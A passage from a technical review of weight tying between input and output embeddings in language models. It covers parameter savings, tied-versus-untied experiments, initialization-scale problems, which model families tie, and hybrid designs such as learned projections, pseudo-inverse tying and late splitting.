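
Abrahao measured variability collapse in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 and the small Qwen2.5 models in this set have tied embeddings, while Pythia does not. The measurements use tokens that occur at least 50 times as the next token in text from WikiText-103.

Abrahao split the variance of the hidden states into differences between tokens and differences between contexts that precede the same token. The second part, which full collapse would reduce to zero, made up 79 to 91 percent of the variance in every model except GPT-2 XL, where it made up 69 percent. The table pairs tied and untied models of roughly similar size.

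| Tied model | Variance within tokens | Untied model | Variance within tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | Pythia-160M | 79.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 78.8% | Pythia-410M | 84.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 80.8% | Pythia-1B | 91.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | Pythia-1.4B | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | Pythia-2.8B | 83.4% |

The tied model has the higher share in two pairs and the lower share in three, so the difference is not consistent. The families also differ in data and architecture. Abrahao treats GPT-2 XL as abnormal because the averages of its token groups lie almost on one line.

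Longer training did not steadily reduce this variation either. In Pythia, the share within tokens fell to between 66 and 68 percent during the first 512 steps, then rose above 83 percent. In OLMo-2-1B, it fell from 99 percent at the start to 73 percent after about a billion tokens of text, and later rose to 80 percent.

Wu and Papyan, by contrast, reported that larger models and longer training greatly reduced variability. But their measure depends on the length of the vectors. It divides the variance within two tokens' classes by the fourth power of the distance between the class means, so doubling the length of every vector cuts the measure to a quarter without changing the relative spread. The class means grew longer with width and training. Final normalisation makes the length of a context vector grow roughly with the square root of the width, which alone would reduce the measure sixteenfold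 between widths 64 and 1,024. Abrahao found that a measure of this kind had created a false trend with model size in an earlier version of the work.

These results do not measure self-duality. Abrahao used the hidden states one layer before the last, whereas the output embeddings multiply the final ones. The closest evidence is that, across four models, groups with more distinct tokens had shorter average output embeddings in all 24 comparisons, and their average hidden states also tended to be shorter. This similarity in length does not show that the output embeddings and hidden states point in the same directions.

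Transformers can approach neural collapse on simpler data. In *Structure Before Collapse*, the largest model's vectors had moved towards the collapsed arrangement by epoch 10,000 on one artificial language with 800 inputs and eight labels. The reported measurements cover variability and equal angles, but not self-duality.

### An experiment that would isolate tying

There appears to be no controlled comparison of self-duality in tied and untied language models. One could adapt the 21-run experiment by training three versions of the same architecture:

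- an ordinary tied model
- an untied model whose two matrices start with identical values
- a tied model that updates the shared matrix only with gradients from its output role

The third version would separate the effect of sharing the vectors from that of the input gradients. If these gradients are the main obstacle to self-duality, blocking them should bring the tied model closer to it. If sharing itself matters, the third version should still differ from the untied model, because its layers must use input vectors that training adjusts only for their role in predicting tokens.

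All three versions should use the same data, optimiser settings and set of random seeds. The untied model would have more parameters, so training a slightly wider tied model could show whether parameter count explains any difference in loss. Comparisons of cosines should still use models of equal width, because width affects how much cosines vary.

The analysis should centre the output embeddings as well as the class means, and report the average cosine and its standard deviation separately for common and rare tokens. Pairing each output embedding with the class mean of a randomly chosen token would show how much agreement to expect by chance. Training the same architecture on balanced data with one correct answer per context would check that the measure approaches 1 when, in theory, it should.

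With 20 runs of each version, the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations between two versions. Wu and Papyan needed at most eight hours per epoch to train a model on one graphics processor and up to six hours to collect its context vectors. Sixty single-epoch runs would therefore take at most about 840 processor-hours, and probably far fewer for a two-layer model.

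## Why did many large models stop tying, and why do others still do it?

As models grow, tying saves a smaller share of their parameters, and a second matrix adds almost no computation at any size. Large models can therefore use two matrices with little proportional increase in size, while small models seem to gain more from using the same parameters for extra layers. But published experiments do not show that untying makes large models better, and several large models still use tied embeddings.

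### How much tying saves

Tying removes one matrix of V × d parameters. Lopardo and colleagues counted what it would save in the untied Pythia models.

| Model | Parameters with two matrices | Saved by tying | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70.4 million | 25.8 million | 37% |
| Pythia-160M | 162.3 million | 38.6 million | 24% |
| Pythia-410M | 405.3 million | 51.5 million | 13% |
| Pythia-1B | 1,011.8 million | 103.0 million | 10% |
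| Pythia-2.8B | 2,775.2 million | 128.8 million | 5% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the matrix grows fivefold and the whole model 39-fold. The matrix grows in proportion to the width d, whereas each layer has about 12d² parameters in these models, and larger models also have more layers. With L layers, the share saved is roughly

V / (12Ld + 2V)

Pythia-70M has 6 layers of width 512, and Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers of width 2,560. Both have the same vocabulary size, so the embeddings' share of the parameters falls as the number of layers and the width increase.

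A larger vocabulary also raises the embedding matrix's share of the parameters. In *Leviathan*, Batley and Saha (2026) trained a tied model of 407 million parameters with a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. The shared matrix has 205 million of those parameters, so untying made the model 50 percent larger. A tied model with the same layers and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 would have about 250 million parameters, and untying it would add only 20 percent.

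### Memory without computation

A second matrix takes up memory, especially during training. According to *Kronecker Embeddings*, typical training with Adam takes about 16 bytes per trainable parameter, partly to store two running averages and a high-precision copy of each one. A matrix the size of Llama-3.1-8B's, with 525 million entries, therefore needs about 8.4 gigabytes. When the trained model runs, the same matrix needs about 1 gigabyte, at two bytes per parameter.

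Untying adds very little computation, because reading a token means copying one row of the input matrix. Multiplying the context vector by the whole output matrix takes far more, but a tied model has to do that too. In Luo and colleagues' 142-million-parameter model, untying increased the number of parameters by 27 percent and raised memory use from 19.48 to 20.25 gigabytes, but the speed was practically the same, at 616,000 tokens per second against 614,000.

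Adding parameters to the layers increases the computation for each token, because every token passes through all the layers. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) gives figures for an untied model with 24 layers of width 2,048. The model's input matrix has 100.7 million parameters, 5.56 percent of the total, and each layer has 67.1 million. Replacing the matrix with fixed codes and adding a 25th layer makes the model 1.85 percent smaller but increases the multiplications per token by about 4 percent, not counting the comparisons between positions in attention.

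A fair comparison of tied and untied models depends on whether computation or the number of parameters is the main limit. Untying adds a second matrix but almost no computation. When the number of parameters is limited, as on a phone, the second matrix uses parameters that could go to extra layers.

### Resizing the two matrices in BERT-like models

Critics of tying most often cite *Rethinking Embedding Coupling in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), in which Chung, Févry and colleagues trained multilingual versions of BERT and fine-tuned them on XTREME, a set of language-understanding tasks in many languages. After pre-training, such a model no longer has to fill in missing words, so its developers usually discard the output matrix. A separate output matrix then adds nothing to the size of the finished model.

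With everything else equal, untying raised the average XTREME score from 62.3 to 62.7 and increased the number of parameters during pre-training from 177 million to 269 million. Scores rose on some tasks, such as XNLI (from 70.7 to 71.3), and fell slightly on others, such as PAWS-X (from 85.3 to 85.0). Chung and colleagues concluded that untying alone makes little difference.

They thought the main advantage of untying was that the two matrices could have different widths. An untied model can use short input vectors and long output vectors, with linear maps to convert between these and the width of the layers. The table shows their results with different widths.

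| Input width | Output width | Layers | Parameters in pre-training | Parameters in fine-tuning | XTREME average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (tied) | 768 (tied) | 12 of width 768 | 177 million | 177 million | 62.3 |
| 768 | 768 | 12 of width 768 | 269 million | 177 million | 62.7 |
| 768 | 128 | 12 of width 768 | 192 million | 177 million | 60.1 |
| 128 | 128 | 12 of width 768 | 115 million | 100 million | 56.6 |
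| 128 | 768 | 12 of width 768 | 192 million | 100 million | 60.2 |
| 128 | 3,072 | 12 of width 768 | 469 million | 100 million | 61.8 |
| 128 | 768 | 12 of width 1,024 | 260 million | 168 million | 64.5 |
| 128 | 768 | 23 of width 768 | 270 million | 178 million | 66.2 |

Shrinking the input vectors from 768 to 128 coordinates lowered the score by 2.5 points and removed 77 million parameters from the finished model. Shrinking the output vectors by the same amount lowered the score by 2.6 points but didn't make the finished model any smaller, because the output matrix had been discarded before the test. Lengthening the output vectors still improved the results. Adding 11 layers for pre-training and then discarding them worked less well, with an average score of 58.0.

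The largest gain came from using the saved parameters to add layers. The last model in the table has almost as many parameters in fine-tuning as the tied one and scores 3.9 points higher. It also has nearly twice as many layers, so it needs far more computation per token. Such a result is to be expected when the number of parameters is limited but computation is not.

Chung and colleagues also looked at why longer output vectors help. With output widths of 128 and 768, deleting the model's last layer improved accuracy on XNLI, which suggests that this layer had specialised in guessing missing words. With a width of 3,072, deleting any layer lowered accuracy. A larger output matrix seems to handle some of the word-guessing, which leaves the layers more useful for other tasks.

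The longer output vectors also matched human judgements of word similarity less closely. On the MEN test, their correlation fell from 36.6 percent at width 128 to 10.8 percent at width 3,072, while accuracy at guessing missing words rose from 59.0 to 62.3 percent. In the untied model with two equally wide matrices, the input vectors scored 39.2 percent and the output vectors 27.7 percent. In LSTMs, Press and Wolf had found that the output vectors matched human judgements better. Chung and colleagues think the depth of the transformer explains the difference.

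RemBERT, a larger model that combined these changes, scored 75.4 on XTREME, compared with 71.4 for the earlier XLM-R. The two models had nearly the same number of parameters during fine-tuning, and RemBERT had trained on 3.5 times fewer tokens. The models also differed in depth, width and languages, so the four-point difference cannot be attributed to untying alone.

Lopardo and colleagues cite this work as showing that tying can harm performance. The direct comparison supports this only weakly, since the difference was 0.4 points and its direction varied between tasks. The larger gains also don't carry over directly to models such as GPT or Llama, which can't discard their output matrix because they need it to generate text.

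### Comparisons in models that predict the next token

More recent experiments compare tied and untied versions of decoder-only models, which predict the next token as GPT-2 does. Each row in the table comes from a separate set of runs, so losses can be compared only within a row.

| Experiment | Parameters when tied | Training tokens | Tied loss | Untied loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, one run each | 142 million | 5.7 billion | 2.807 | 2.813 |
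| Luo and colleagues, two tied runs and one untied | 142 million | 5.7 billion | 2.874 | 2.882 |
| Luo and colleagues, one run each | 330 million | 13 billion | 2.643 | 2.646 |
| Batley and Saha, one run each | 407 million | 8.4 billion | 2.784 | 2.801 |

The untied model did slightly worse in every row, although it always had more parameters. The differences are small enough to be chance. Luo and colleagues' two tied runs in the second row differ by 0.008, which is as large as the gap between their average and the untied run. These experiments give no reason to think that tying hurts at this scale, but they don't show that it helps either.

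Luo and colleagues' results also bear on the idea that tying helps mainly when a model sees its text repeatedly. Their 142-million-parameter models trained on less text than the collection contained, so they did not need to repeat any of it. Tying did no harm, even though there was little overfitting for it to prevent.

In Batley and Saha's experiment, the untied model was 0.178 behind after 0.26 billion training tokens but only 0.017 behind at the end. They concluded that learning two separate matrices for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens is hard and takes longer than their training budget allowed. That budget was about 20 tokens per parameter for the tied model, close to a common estimate of the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation. The gap was closing more and more slowly, so the curve doesn't show whether the untied model would eventually have come out ahead.

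*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Untying mainly sped up convergence, and with enough data the tied model did about as well in the end. The two experiments differ in architecture, vocabulary and training settings, any of which could affect the early phase. In both, the difference becomes small later in training.

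Size may also matter for very small models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* found that a model with 4 million parameters did better untied, while one with 75 million did better tied. The paper attributes the first result to the smaller model's limited capacity. At that size, adding a second matrix makes the model much larger.

None of these experiments reaches the scale at which developers have mostly stopped tying. DeepSeek-V3, an untied model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as Batley and Saha's models. If untying helps only after very long training, experiments of this size would not show the benefit.

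### Layers as a better use of parameters

As an alternative to untying, Luo and colleagues also deepened their tied 330-million-parameter model from 24 to 28 layers, which adds roughly as many parameters. This lowered the loss from 2.643 to 2.626, whereas untying raised it to 2.646. However, the deeper model had an advantage in computation over the untied model, because it used a sixth more layers for every token.

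The developers of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, reached the same conclusion. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of their published guide, tying saved 17 percent of the parameters in their 1.5-billion-parameter test model, and adding layers improved the model more than using the same number of parameters for a separate output matrix. Hugging Face's announcement, *SmolLM3*, confirms that the model ties its embeddings, as did its predecessor, SmolLM2.

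These two results explain why a developer with a fixed parameter budget would tie the embeddings, but they are much less relevant to a developer with limited computation. Four more layers would slow training and increase the computation needed for each generated token, whereas a second embedding matrix would do neither.

### Which models tie

The table lists some well-known model families by year of release. The entries for Qwen3, OLMo and DeepSeek-V3 come from Lopardo and colleagues, and those for Llama and Gemma come from *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*.

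| Family | Released | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 | Up to 540 billion | None |
| Pythia | 2023 | None | 70 million to 12 billion |
| Command R | 2024 | 35 billion | None |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 2024 | 1 and 3 billion | 8 billion and above |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | None | 671 billion |
| Gemma 1 to 3 | 2024–2025 | All sizes, up to 27 billion | None |
| OLMo 2 and 3 | 2024–2025 | None | All sizes, from 1 to 32 billion |
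| SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 | 2024–2025 | All sizes, up to 3 billion | None |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 0.6 to 4 billion | 8 billion and above |

The newest entries date from 2025, so the table does not show whether releases in 2026 have kept to the same pattern.

Llama and Qwen3 follow a simple rule in which small models are tied and large ones are untied. Qwen3's developers judged a second matrix worth adding at 8B but not at 4B, although its relative size changes little between the two. It would have made Qwen3-4B about 10 percent larger, and it accounts for about 8 percent of Qwen3-8B.

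Other families are exceptions to the pattern of small models tying and large ones not. OLMo 2 has separate matrices even at 1 billion parameters, where the second matrix is a large share of the model. Google's PaLM shared one matrix at 540 billion parameters, although this saved less than 1 percent of the total. Cohere's Command R has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and its shared matrix is about 6 percent of the model. Google's largest Gemma 3 model also ties and has a very large vocabulary, so a second matrix would add about 5 percent to the model's size. A large vocabulary may explain why some families tie at sizes where others don't, but it can't explain why PaLM did.

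### Reasons that developers have given

Developers who tie the embeddings usually mention model size. According to the first Gemma report, sharing the embeddings makes the model smaller. When Alibaba released Qwen2 in 2024, it said that it preferred tying in small models because embeddings make up a large share of their parameters.

Clear explanations from developers who untie are harder to find. The 2023 report on the first Qwen models attributes the choice to preliminary experiments and describes it as accepting higher memory use for better performance. This is direct evidence that one developer saw a benefit, but the report gives no figures from those experiments, so readers cannot judge how large the benefit was. Pythia's developers used separate matrices for a reason unrelated to performance, because these were thought to make it easier to study how a model works.

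Lopardo and colleagues write that the Qwen3 developers explicitly cite the trade-off between saving parameters and learning better representations. The Qwen3 report lists which models are tied, but it does not appear to explain why. Alibaba's statements about Qwen2 make the explanation plausible, but it seems to be an inference for Qwen3.

### Reasons that others have inferred

Lopardo and colleagues think tying gives the first layers poor input vectors because the shared matrix resembles an output matrix. In a small model, the saved parameters outweigh this harm. Above a billion parameters, the saving becomes negligible but the harm remains, so they recommend untying whenever the parameter budget allows.

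The claim about savings is sound, although 10 percent at a billion parameters is not negligible. The claim about tying's drawbacks rests on the tuned-lens results, which have problems of their own, and on the assumption that untying improves large models. Lopardo and colleagues treat that improvement as an established fact to be explained, but the controlled comparisons above did not find it. Developers' choices are only indirect evidence, since a developer may untie simply because doing so adds relatively few parameters.

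*Revisiting Shared Embeddings at the Output of Language Models*, a post on the Chinese machine-learning blog kexue.fm, gives a similar explanation for the decline of tying, without the claim about the first layers. It attributes the decline mainly to the embeddings becoming a small part of the model, and says the findings of Chung and colleagues added to doubts about tying.

*Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* suggests that more models may tie their embeddings in the coming years, because the developers of models such as Llama, Mistral and the first OLMo have published so few tests of tying. If the current practice is based on so little testing, some of it may be habit, with developers reusing the design of the previous model.

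### One starting scale for two roles

Sharing a matrix also creates a practical problem at the start of training. kexue.fm analyzes it for a model whose shared vectors s_i start with random entries of mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so each vector has a length of about σ√d.

Many training recipes start the layers so that their corrections are close to zero. The state that reaches the end is then still the vector of the token just read. The final normalisation brings it to length √d, which amounts to dividing it by σ:

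h ≈ s_i / σ

The token's logit for itself is therefore

s_i · s_i / σ ≈ dσ

The other tokens' vectors are nearly perpendicular to s_i, so their logits are much smaller and average about zero. The next token is rarely the same as the current one, so the loss starts at about

ln(e^(dσ) + V − 1)

A uniform guess has a loss of ln V. If dσ is much larger than this, the untrained model gives high probability to wrong tokens, because it predicts that every token will repeat, as a tied model without layers does. The table shows the estimate for the smallest GPT-2, which has d = 768 and V = 50,257, so ln V is 10.8.

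| Standard deviation σ | Self-logit dσ | Estimated starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 768 |
| 0.036 (1/√d) | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| 0.02 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| 0.014 (ln V / d) | 10.8 | 11.5 |

The problem grows with width. According to Hugging Face's guide *The Smol Training Playbook*, modern models typically initialize their weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 or 0.006. At the width of Llama-3.1-8B, a tied model whose layers added nothing would start with a loss of about 82 or 25, respectively, compared with 11.8 for a uniform guess. The actual losses are lower because untrained layers do add something.

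An untied model avoids this because a token's input and output vectors start out random and independent. Their dot product is close to zero, and so is the token's logit for itself. The developer can also choose a different scale for each matrix.

### A run that started badly

In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32g*, Thomas (2026) trained a model like the smallest GPT-2 on 3.3 billion tokens, once with separate input and output embedding matrices and once with a shared one. Tying reduced the model from 163 to 124 million parameters but shortened training by only 1.5 percent, and it raised the test loss from 3.692 to 3.874.

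This gap is much larger than in any of the experiments above, and in the opposite direction. But the tied model started with a loss of about 460, whereas such models normally start at about 11. By default, the software library PyTorch fills an input matrix with random numbers of standard deviation 1, and an output matrix with random numbers between −0.036 and 0.036. Tying replaced the small output values with the large input ones.

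The formula predicts a starting loss of 768 for σ = 1. Thomas's model also adds a positional vector of the same scale to each token vector, which lowers the prediction to 768/√2, or about 543. The untrained layers probably account for most of the remaining difference between 543 and 460.

Thomas noticed the cause but let the run continue because the loss had fallen to about 8 by the second checkpoint. The early phase may still have harmed the model, so the result doesn't separate the effect of tying from the effect of a bad starting scale. OpenAI's original GPT-2 of the same size is tied and scored 3.500 on Thomas's test text, although it probably trained for much longer.

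### Ways to fix the starting scale

One remedy is to reduce σ to ln V / d, which makes dσ equal to ln V, so the model starts close to a uniform guess. But small token vectors cause problems with gradients on the input side. kexue.fm points out that the gradients can become too small for the computer to represent. They can also become too large, because normalising a short vector magnifies any change to it, so the gradients that reach the embeddings grow as the vectors shrink.

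Other remedies keep the vectors long and make the final state differ from the input vector. One is to add an extra matrix after the final normalisation that starts as a random rotation, which is close to what BERT does. Another is to swap the two halves of the final state. This has a similar effect because the two halves of a random vector are nearly perpendicular, and it adds no parameters.

In kexue.fm's experiments, the smaller σ converged slowest, while the other remedies, including untying, were about equally fast. All of them seemed to reach roughly the same final performance. The post gives no figures, but the result suggests that the starting scale is a fixable problem and a poor reason to give up tying.

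Developers of large tied models have found ways to make the shared vectors suit both roles. PaLM's developers initialized the vectors with a standard deviation of 1, which suits the input role, and divided the logits by √d to compensate on the output side. The original transformer does the reverse. It multiplies the vectors by √d on the input side, so the stored vectors can be small enough for the output role.

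The same conflict arises with weight decay. Hugging Face cites earlier work on OLMo 2 which found that exempting the embeddings from weight decay makes training more stable, because it prevents the input vectors from becoming too short. An untied model can exempt the input matrix and still apply weight decay to the output matrix, where large values can make the logits grow, but a tied model has to treat both the same way. However, SmolLM3's developers saw nearly identical results in test runs with and without the exemption.

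### One matrix on two machines

Very large models do not fit on one processor, so developers often split them by layers, a method called pipeline parallelism. Each group of processors holds consecutive layers and passes its states to the next group.

An untied model stores its input matrix with the first layers and its output matrix with the last, but a tied model needs the shared matrix in both places. Usually, each end stores a copy. At every training step, the two ends exchange and sum their gradients so that both copies receive the same update.

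Tying therefore loses much of its memory advantage during this kind of training, because the copies take up as much space as two separate matrices would, though it still makes the finished model smaller. It also adds communication that an untied model does not need. For a matrix the size of Llama-3.1-8B's, each exchange would involve about 2.1 gigabytes of gradients at four bytes per entry. A fast network link can carry that in about 0.05 seconds, and the exchange happens only once per training step, which takes several seconds in a large run. This adds little time, but developers have to write and test the extra code, and a mistake would let the two copies diverge without any error message.

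Large models often split an embedding matrix across processors by vocabulary. *Kronecker Embeddings* notes that the processors then have to communicate on every forward and backward pass. This applies whether or not the model is tied, but an untied model has two such matrices to split instead of one.

Even on a small scale, a shared matrix needs special handling. When Thomas first tried to save his tied model, the program stopped with an error because two named parameters occupied the same memory. A different save function fixed the problem.

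Whether a tied model needs two copies of its shared matrix also depends on how developers arrange the layers across processors. DeepSeek-V3's developers placed the first and last layers on the same group of processors during training, because the model's additional prediction module reuses both the input and output matrices. A tied model arranged this way would need only one copy.

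## Are there options between one shared matrix and two separate ones?

Several designs let a token's input and output vectors differ without training two full matrices. Some of them lower the loss, but most of the experiments that showed this also changed something else about the model. The comparisons that come closest to isolating the effect of letting the vectors differ show a small benefit or none.

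The table orders the designs by how much they let the input and output vectors of token t differ. The last column gives the number of parameters each design would add to a tied model with the width and vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Design | Input vector | Output vector | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying | s_t | s_t | 0 |
| Pseudo-inverse tying | T⁻¹ b_t | T b_t | 8.4 million |
| Learned projection | s_t | Pᵀ s_t | 16.8 million |
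| Tying, then splitting | s_t, later e_t | s_t, later u_t | 525 million after the split |
| Input computed from the token's number | f(t) | u_t | 3.3 million |
| Input computed from the token's bytes | Wᵀ κ_t | u_t | 33.6 million |
| No tying | e_t | u_t | 525 million |

Scaling the input gradient, as Lopardo and colleagues did, is not in the table because the two vectors stay equal.

### A learned projection

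Press and Wolf inserted a d-by-d matrix P between the context vector and the shared matrix, so the list of logits became S P h. They also added 0.15 times the norm of P to the loss, which keeps P small. The logit of one token is

z_t = s_t · (P h) = (Pᵀ s_t) · h

The model therefore uses s_t as the token's input vector and Pᵀ s_t as its effective output vector. The dot product of two effective output vectors is s_a · P Pᵀ s_b. If P is a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform rescaling by c, then P Pᵀ = c² I, so every dot product is multiplied by c² and all angles stay the same. Any other P changes some angles.

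Suppose that Pᵀ adds half of a vector's second coordinate to its first. The shared vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) then give these cosines:

| Pair | As inputs | As outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Barack, Obama | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Obama, the | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Barack, the | 0 | 0.45 |

A rotation preserves the angles between output vectors but changes their dot products with the input vectors. Ignoring normalisation, the direct path now gives token j after token i the score s_j · P s_i. If P is not symmetric, "Obama" can score higher after "Barack" than "Barack" does after "Obama", which plain tying does not allow on this path.

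P can also help with pairs such as "a" and "an", which need similar output vectors but different input vectors. If their input vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), a P that removes the third coordinate makes their output vectors equal, while the input vectors stay a distance of 2 apart. But the same P applies to every token, so two tokens with identical input vectors always have identical output vectors. P also could not reproduce the separate matrices of OLMo-1B-0724, because no linear map turns one into the other.

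Press and Wolf tested the projection in their small LSTM, where P has 40,000 parameters, compared with two million for a second embedding matrix. The table gives test perplexities.

| Text | Untied | Tied | Untied with P | Tied with P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 114.5 | 112.4 | 111.7 | 100.9 |
| text8 | 195.3 | 187.1 | 199.0 | 183.2 |
| IMDB | 94.3 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.5 |
| BBC | 110.8 | 106.8 | 108.7 | 98.9 |

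On all four texts, tying and the projection P together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. On Penn Treebank, for example, tying alone lowered perplexity by 2.1 and P alone by 2.8, but together they lowered it by 13.6. This suggests that a tied model benefits from P partly because P lets the input and output roles differ.

The penalty complicates this reading because it pulls P towards zero, which shrinks the logits and makes the predictions less confident. That helps a model that overfits. Adding P to the tied model raised its training perplexity on Penn Treebank from 36.4 to 53.5, as strong regularisation would. The projection did not help the large models, which already used dropout. A run with P but no penalty would have shown how much of the gain came from regularisation.

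### Later maps for recurrent networks

*How to Represent a Word and Predict It, Too* (Gulordava, Aina and Boleda, 2018) also places a linear map between a recurrent network's hidden state and its shared matrix. The paper reports results as good as or better than those of plain tying, and argues that with such a map even word2vec can use the same vectors for input and output.

Pappas, Miculicich Werlen and Henderson (2018), in *Beyond Weight Tying*, went further in a translation model. They mapped both the shared vectors and the context vector into a joint space:

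z_t = σ(A s_t + a) · σ(B h + b) + c_t

A and B are learned matrices, a and b are learned offsets, c_t is a bias for each token, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. Because of σ, the output vectors need not be a linear function of the input vectors. Developers can also choose the width of the joint space to give the output side more or less capacity without changing the rest of the model.

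*Improving Low Compute Language Modeling with In-Domain Embedding Initialisation* (2020) describes this as a more advanced form of tying that accounts for the different roles of input and output embeddings. It draws the simpler conclusion that tying should be avoided where possible.

### Pseudo-inverse tying

Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, proposed a stricter scheme. It starts from a matrix B with one row b_t per token, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. A learned d-by-d matrix T then gives the two vectors of each token:

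e_t = T⁻¹ b_t and u_t = T b_t

T is symmetric and positive definite, so it stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular directions without flipping any of them. If T doubles lengths along one of these directions on the output side, it halves them along the same direction on the input side.

Suppose the rows of B for "Barack", "Obama" and "the" point 120 degrees apart, with "Barack" along the first coordinate, and T doubles that coordinate. The cosine between "Obama" and "the" is then −0.5 in B, −0.85 in the input embeddings and 0.14 in the output embeddings.

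The purpose of the scheme is to make the two matrices undo each other:

W_Eᵀ W_U h = T⁻¹ Bᵀ B T h = h

Multiplying each input embedding by its token's logit and adding the results gives back the original context vector. Gu and colleagues argue that this consistency makes training more stable and helps methods such as the logit lens.

The scheme is a special case of the learned projection, because u_t = T² e_t. However, it lacks the general projection's advantage for word order. On the direct path, T and its inverse cancel, so token j after token i scores b_j · b_i. This score is symmetric in i and j, as in a plain tied model.

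Gu and colleagues compared it with ordinary tying in models that continued training from a released checkpoint and in models trained from scratch. The table gives final training losses because they did not report losses on held-out text.

| Model | Started from | Tied | Pseudo-inverse tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4-350M-Base | Checkpoint | 3.482 | 2.760 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | Checkpoint | 3.526 | 3.336 |
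| Cerebras-GPT, 256 million | Checkpoint | 2.311 | 2.304 |
| Cerebras-GPT, 590 million | Checkpoint | 3.523 | 3.714 |
| Cerebras-GPT, 1.3 billion | Checkpoint | 3.025 | 2.821 |
| Llama-like, 303 million | Random values | 2.875 | 3.915 |
| Llama-like, 613 million | Random values | 3.599 | 4.027 |
| Llama-like, 1.2 billion | Random values | 2.907 | 4.174 |

The scheme did better in four of the five checkpoint runs shown, and also in the instruction-tuned versions of Granite and Qwen3. It did much worse in all three runs that started from random values. Gu and colleagues suggest that the constraint is too restrictive early in training.

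A simpler explanation is that they kept B fixed by default and trained only T. In a model that starts from random values, the rows of B stay random and nearly perpendicular throughout training. "Dog" and "cat" can move closer together only through a map that also applies to every other token. A model that starts from a checkpoint starts with useful rows. Training B as well, which the method allows, would show whether the constraint or the fixed matrix causes the problem.

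The tied baselines also raise doubts, because some may have been run with unsuitable settings. Larger models normally do better, but two of these finished with a much higher loss than smaller ones: the tied 613-million-parameter model did worse than the one half its size, and the 590-million-parameter Cerebras model did worse than the 256-million one.

Gu and colleagues' misalignment results add to the doubt. They measure misalignment by comparing a set of directions extracted from the input matrix with a set extracted from the output matrix. If a model shares one matrix, the two sets are identical and the misalignment is zero, yet they report a cosine distance of up to 0.124 for their tied models. Either they measured something other than what they describe, or the baselines did not keep the two matrices equal, in which case the experiment did not compare the scheme with tying.

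### Tying first and splitting later

A model can also share one matrix at the start of training and use two at the end. The best evidence comes from a public contest to train a small GPT-2-like model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time. The contestants had used separate matrices since an early record-setting run.

In December 2025, the contestant varunneal tied the two matrices again in *Retie Embedding and LM Head* (2025), hoping to save time on communication between processors and expecting to need more training steps. The model instead needed 55 fewer steps, and training time fell from 127.1 to 123.9 seconds. But varunneal also changed the initial values, removed a special learning rate for the input embeddings and adjusted the 8-bit arithmetic, so tying may not have caused the improvement.

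Another contributor, ClassicLarry, then suggested splitting the matrix after two-thirds of training. At that point, the program copies the shared matrix into a new input matrix, together with Adam's running averages. The split itself does not change the predictions, but from then on each matrix receives gradients only from its own role.

Two days later, varunneal (2025) set another record with this method and several other changes, then removed the changes one at a time. The average loss over five runs was 3.2789 with the split and 3.2812 when the model stayed tied to the end. The difference of 0.0023 is small but probably not chance (p is about 0.02), since the standard deviations across runs were only 0.0015 and 0.0006. Removing another change, which trained the model to predict several tokens ahead, raised the loss more, by 0.0066.

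This is the cleanest comparison among the designs in this section. The two versions share their architecture, data and first two-thirds of training, and differ only in whether the input and output matrices separate afterwards. Splitting adds a full matrix of parameters, but so would any design with two independent matrices. Separating the matrices late in training gave a small benefit, but the comparison does not show that tying early was better than never tying, because varunneal did not include a model with separate matrices throughout.

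ClassicLarry tentatively suggests that because each batch contains only some tokens, the input matrix receives sparse gradients and benefits early in training from the denser output gradients. Later, on this account, the two roles need different vectors. This fits Bertolotti and Cazzola's suspicion about tying, but Batley and Saha's results on whether tied models learn faster at first are the opposite of those in *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation*.

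Fine-tuning software can also untie the input and output embeddings without the developer asking for it. According to *Bus-Conditioned Zero-Shot Trajectory Generation via Task Arithmetic* (2026), the Unsloth library does this when a developer adds new tokens to a model's vocabulary. The new tokens then have separate input and output vectors, and anyone who saves or merges the model has to handle both.

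### Leviathan

The remaining designs keep the two roles apart throughout training but make the input side very small. Batley and Saha called their version Leviathan. It has an ordinary output matrix and computes each input vector from the token's number in the vocabulary:

1. It writes the number with three digits in base 59, which is enough for 205,379 tokens.
2. Each digit selects a vector of 128 numbers from a small table, and the three vectors are added.
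3. Eight separate units each map this sum to coordinates between 0 and 1, and pass those through smooth learned curves. Multiplying the curves' values together gives 64 numbers per unit.
4. A linear map brings each unit's 64 numbers to the model's width, and the input vector is the total.

Token 100,000 has the digits 28, 42 and 54, while token 100,001 has 28, 42 and 55. Because they share two digits, training on one as input also changes the input vector of the other, and rare tokens get more updates than they would in a table. The tokeniser numbers tokens largely in the order it created them, so tokens with consecutive numbers need not be related words.

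At a width of 2,048, the function has about 2.25 million parameters, compared with 410 million for an input table. Batley and Saha trained each model once on the Pile, with the same layers, data order and optimiser settings as a tied baseline.

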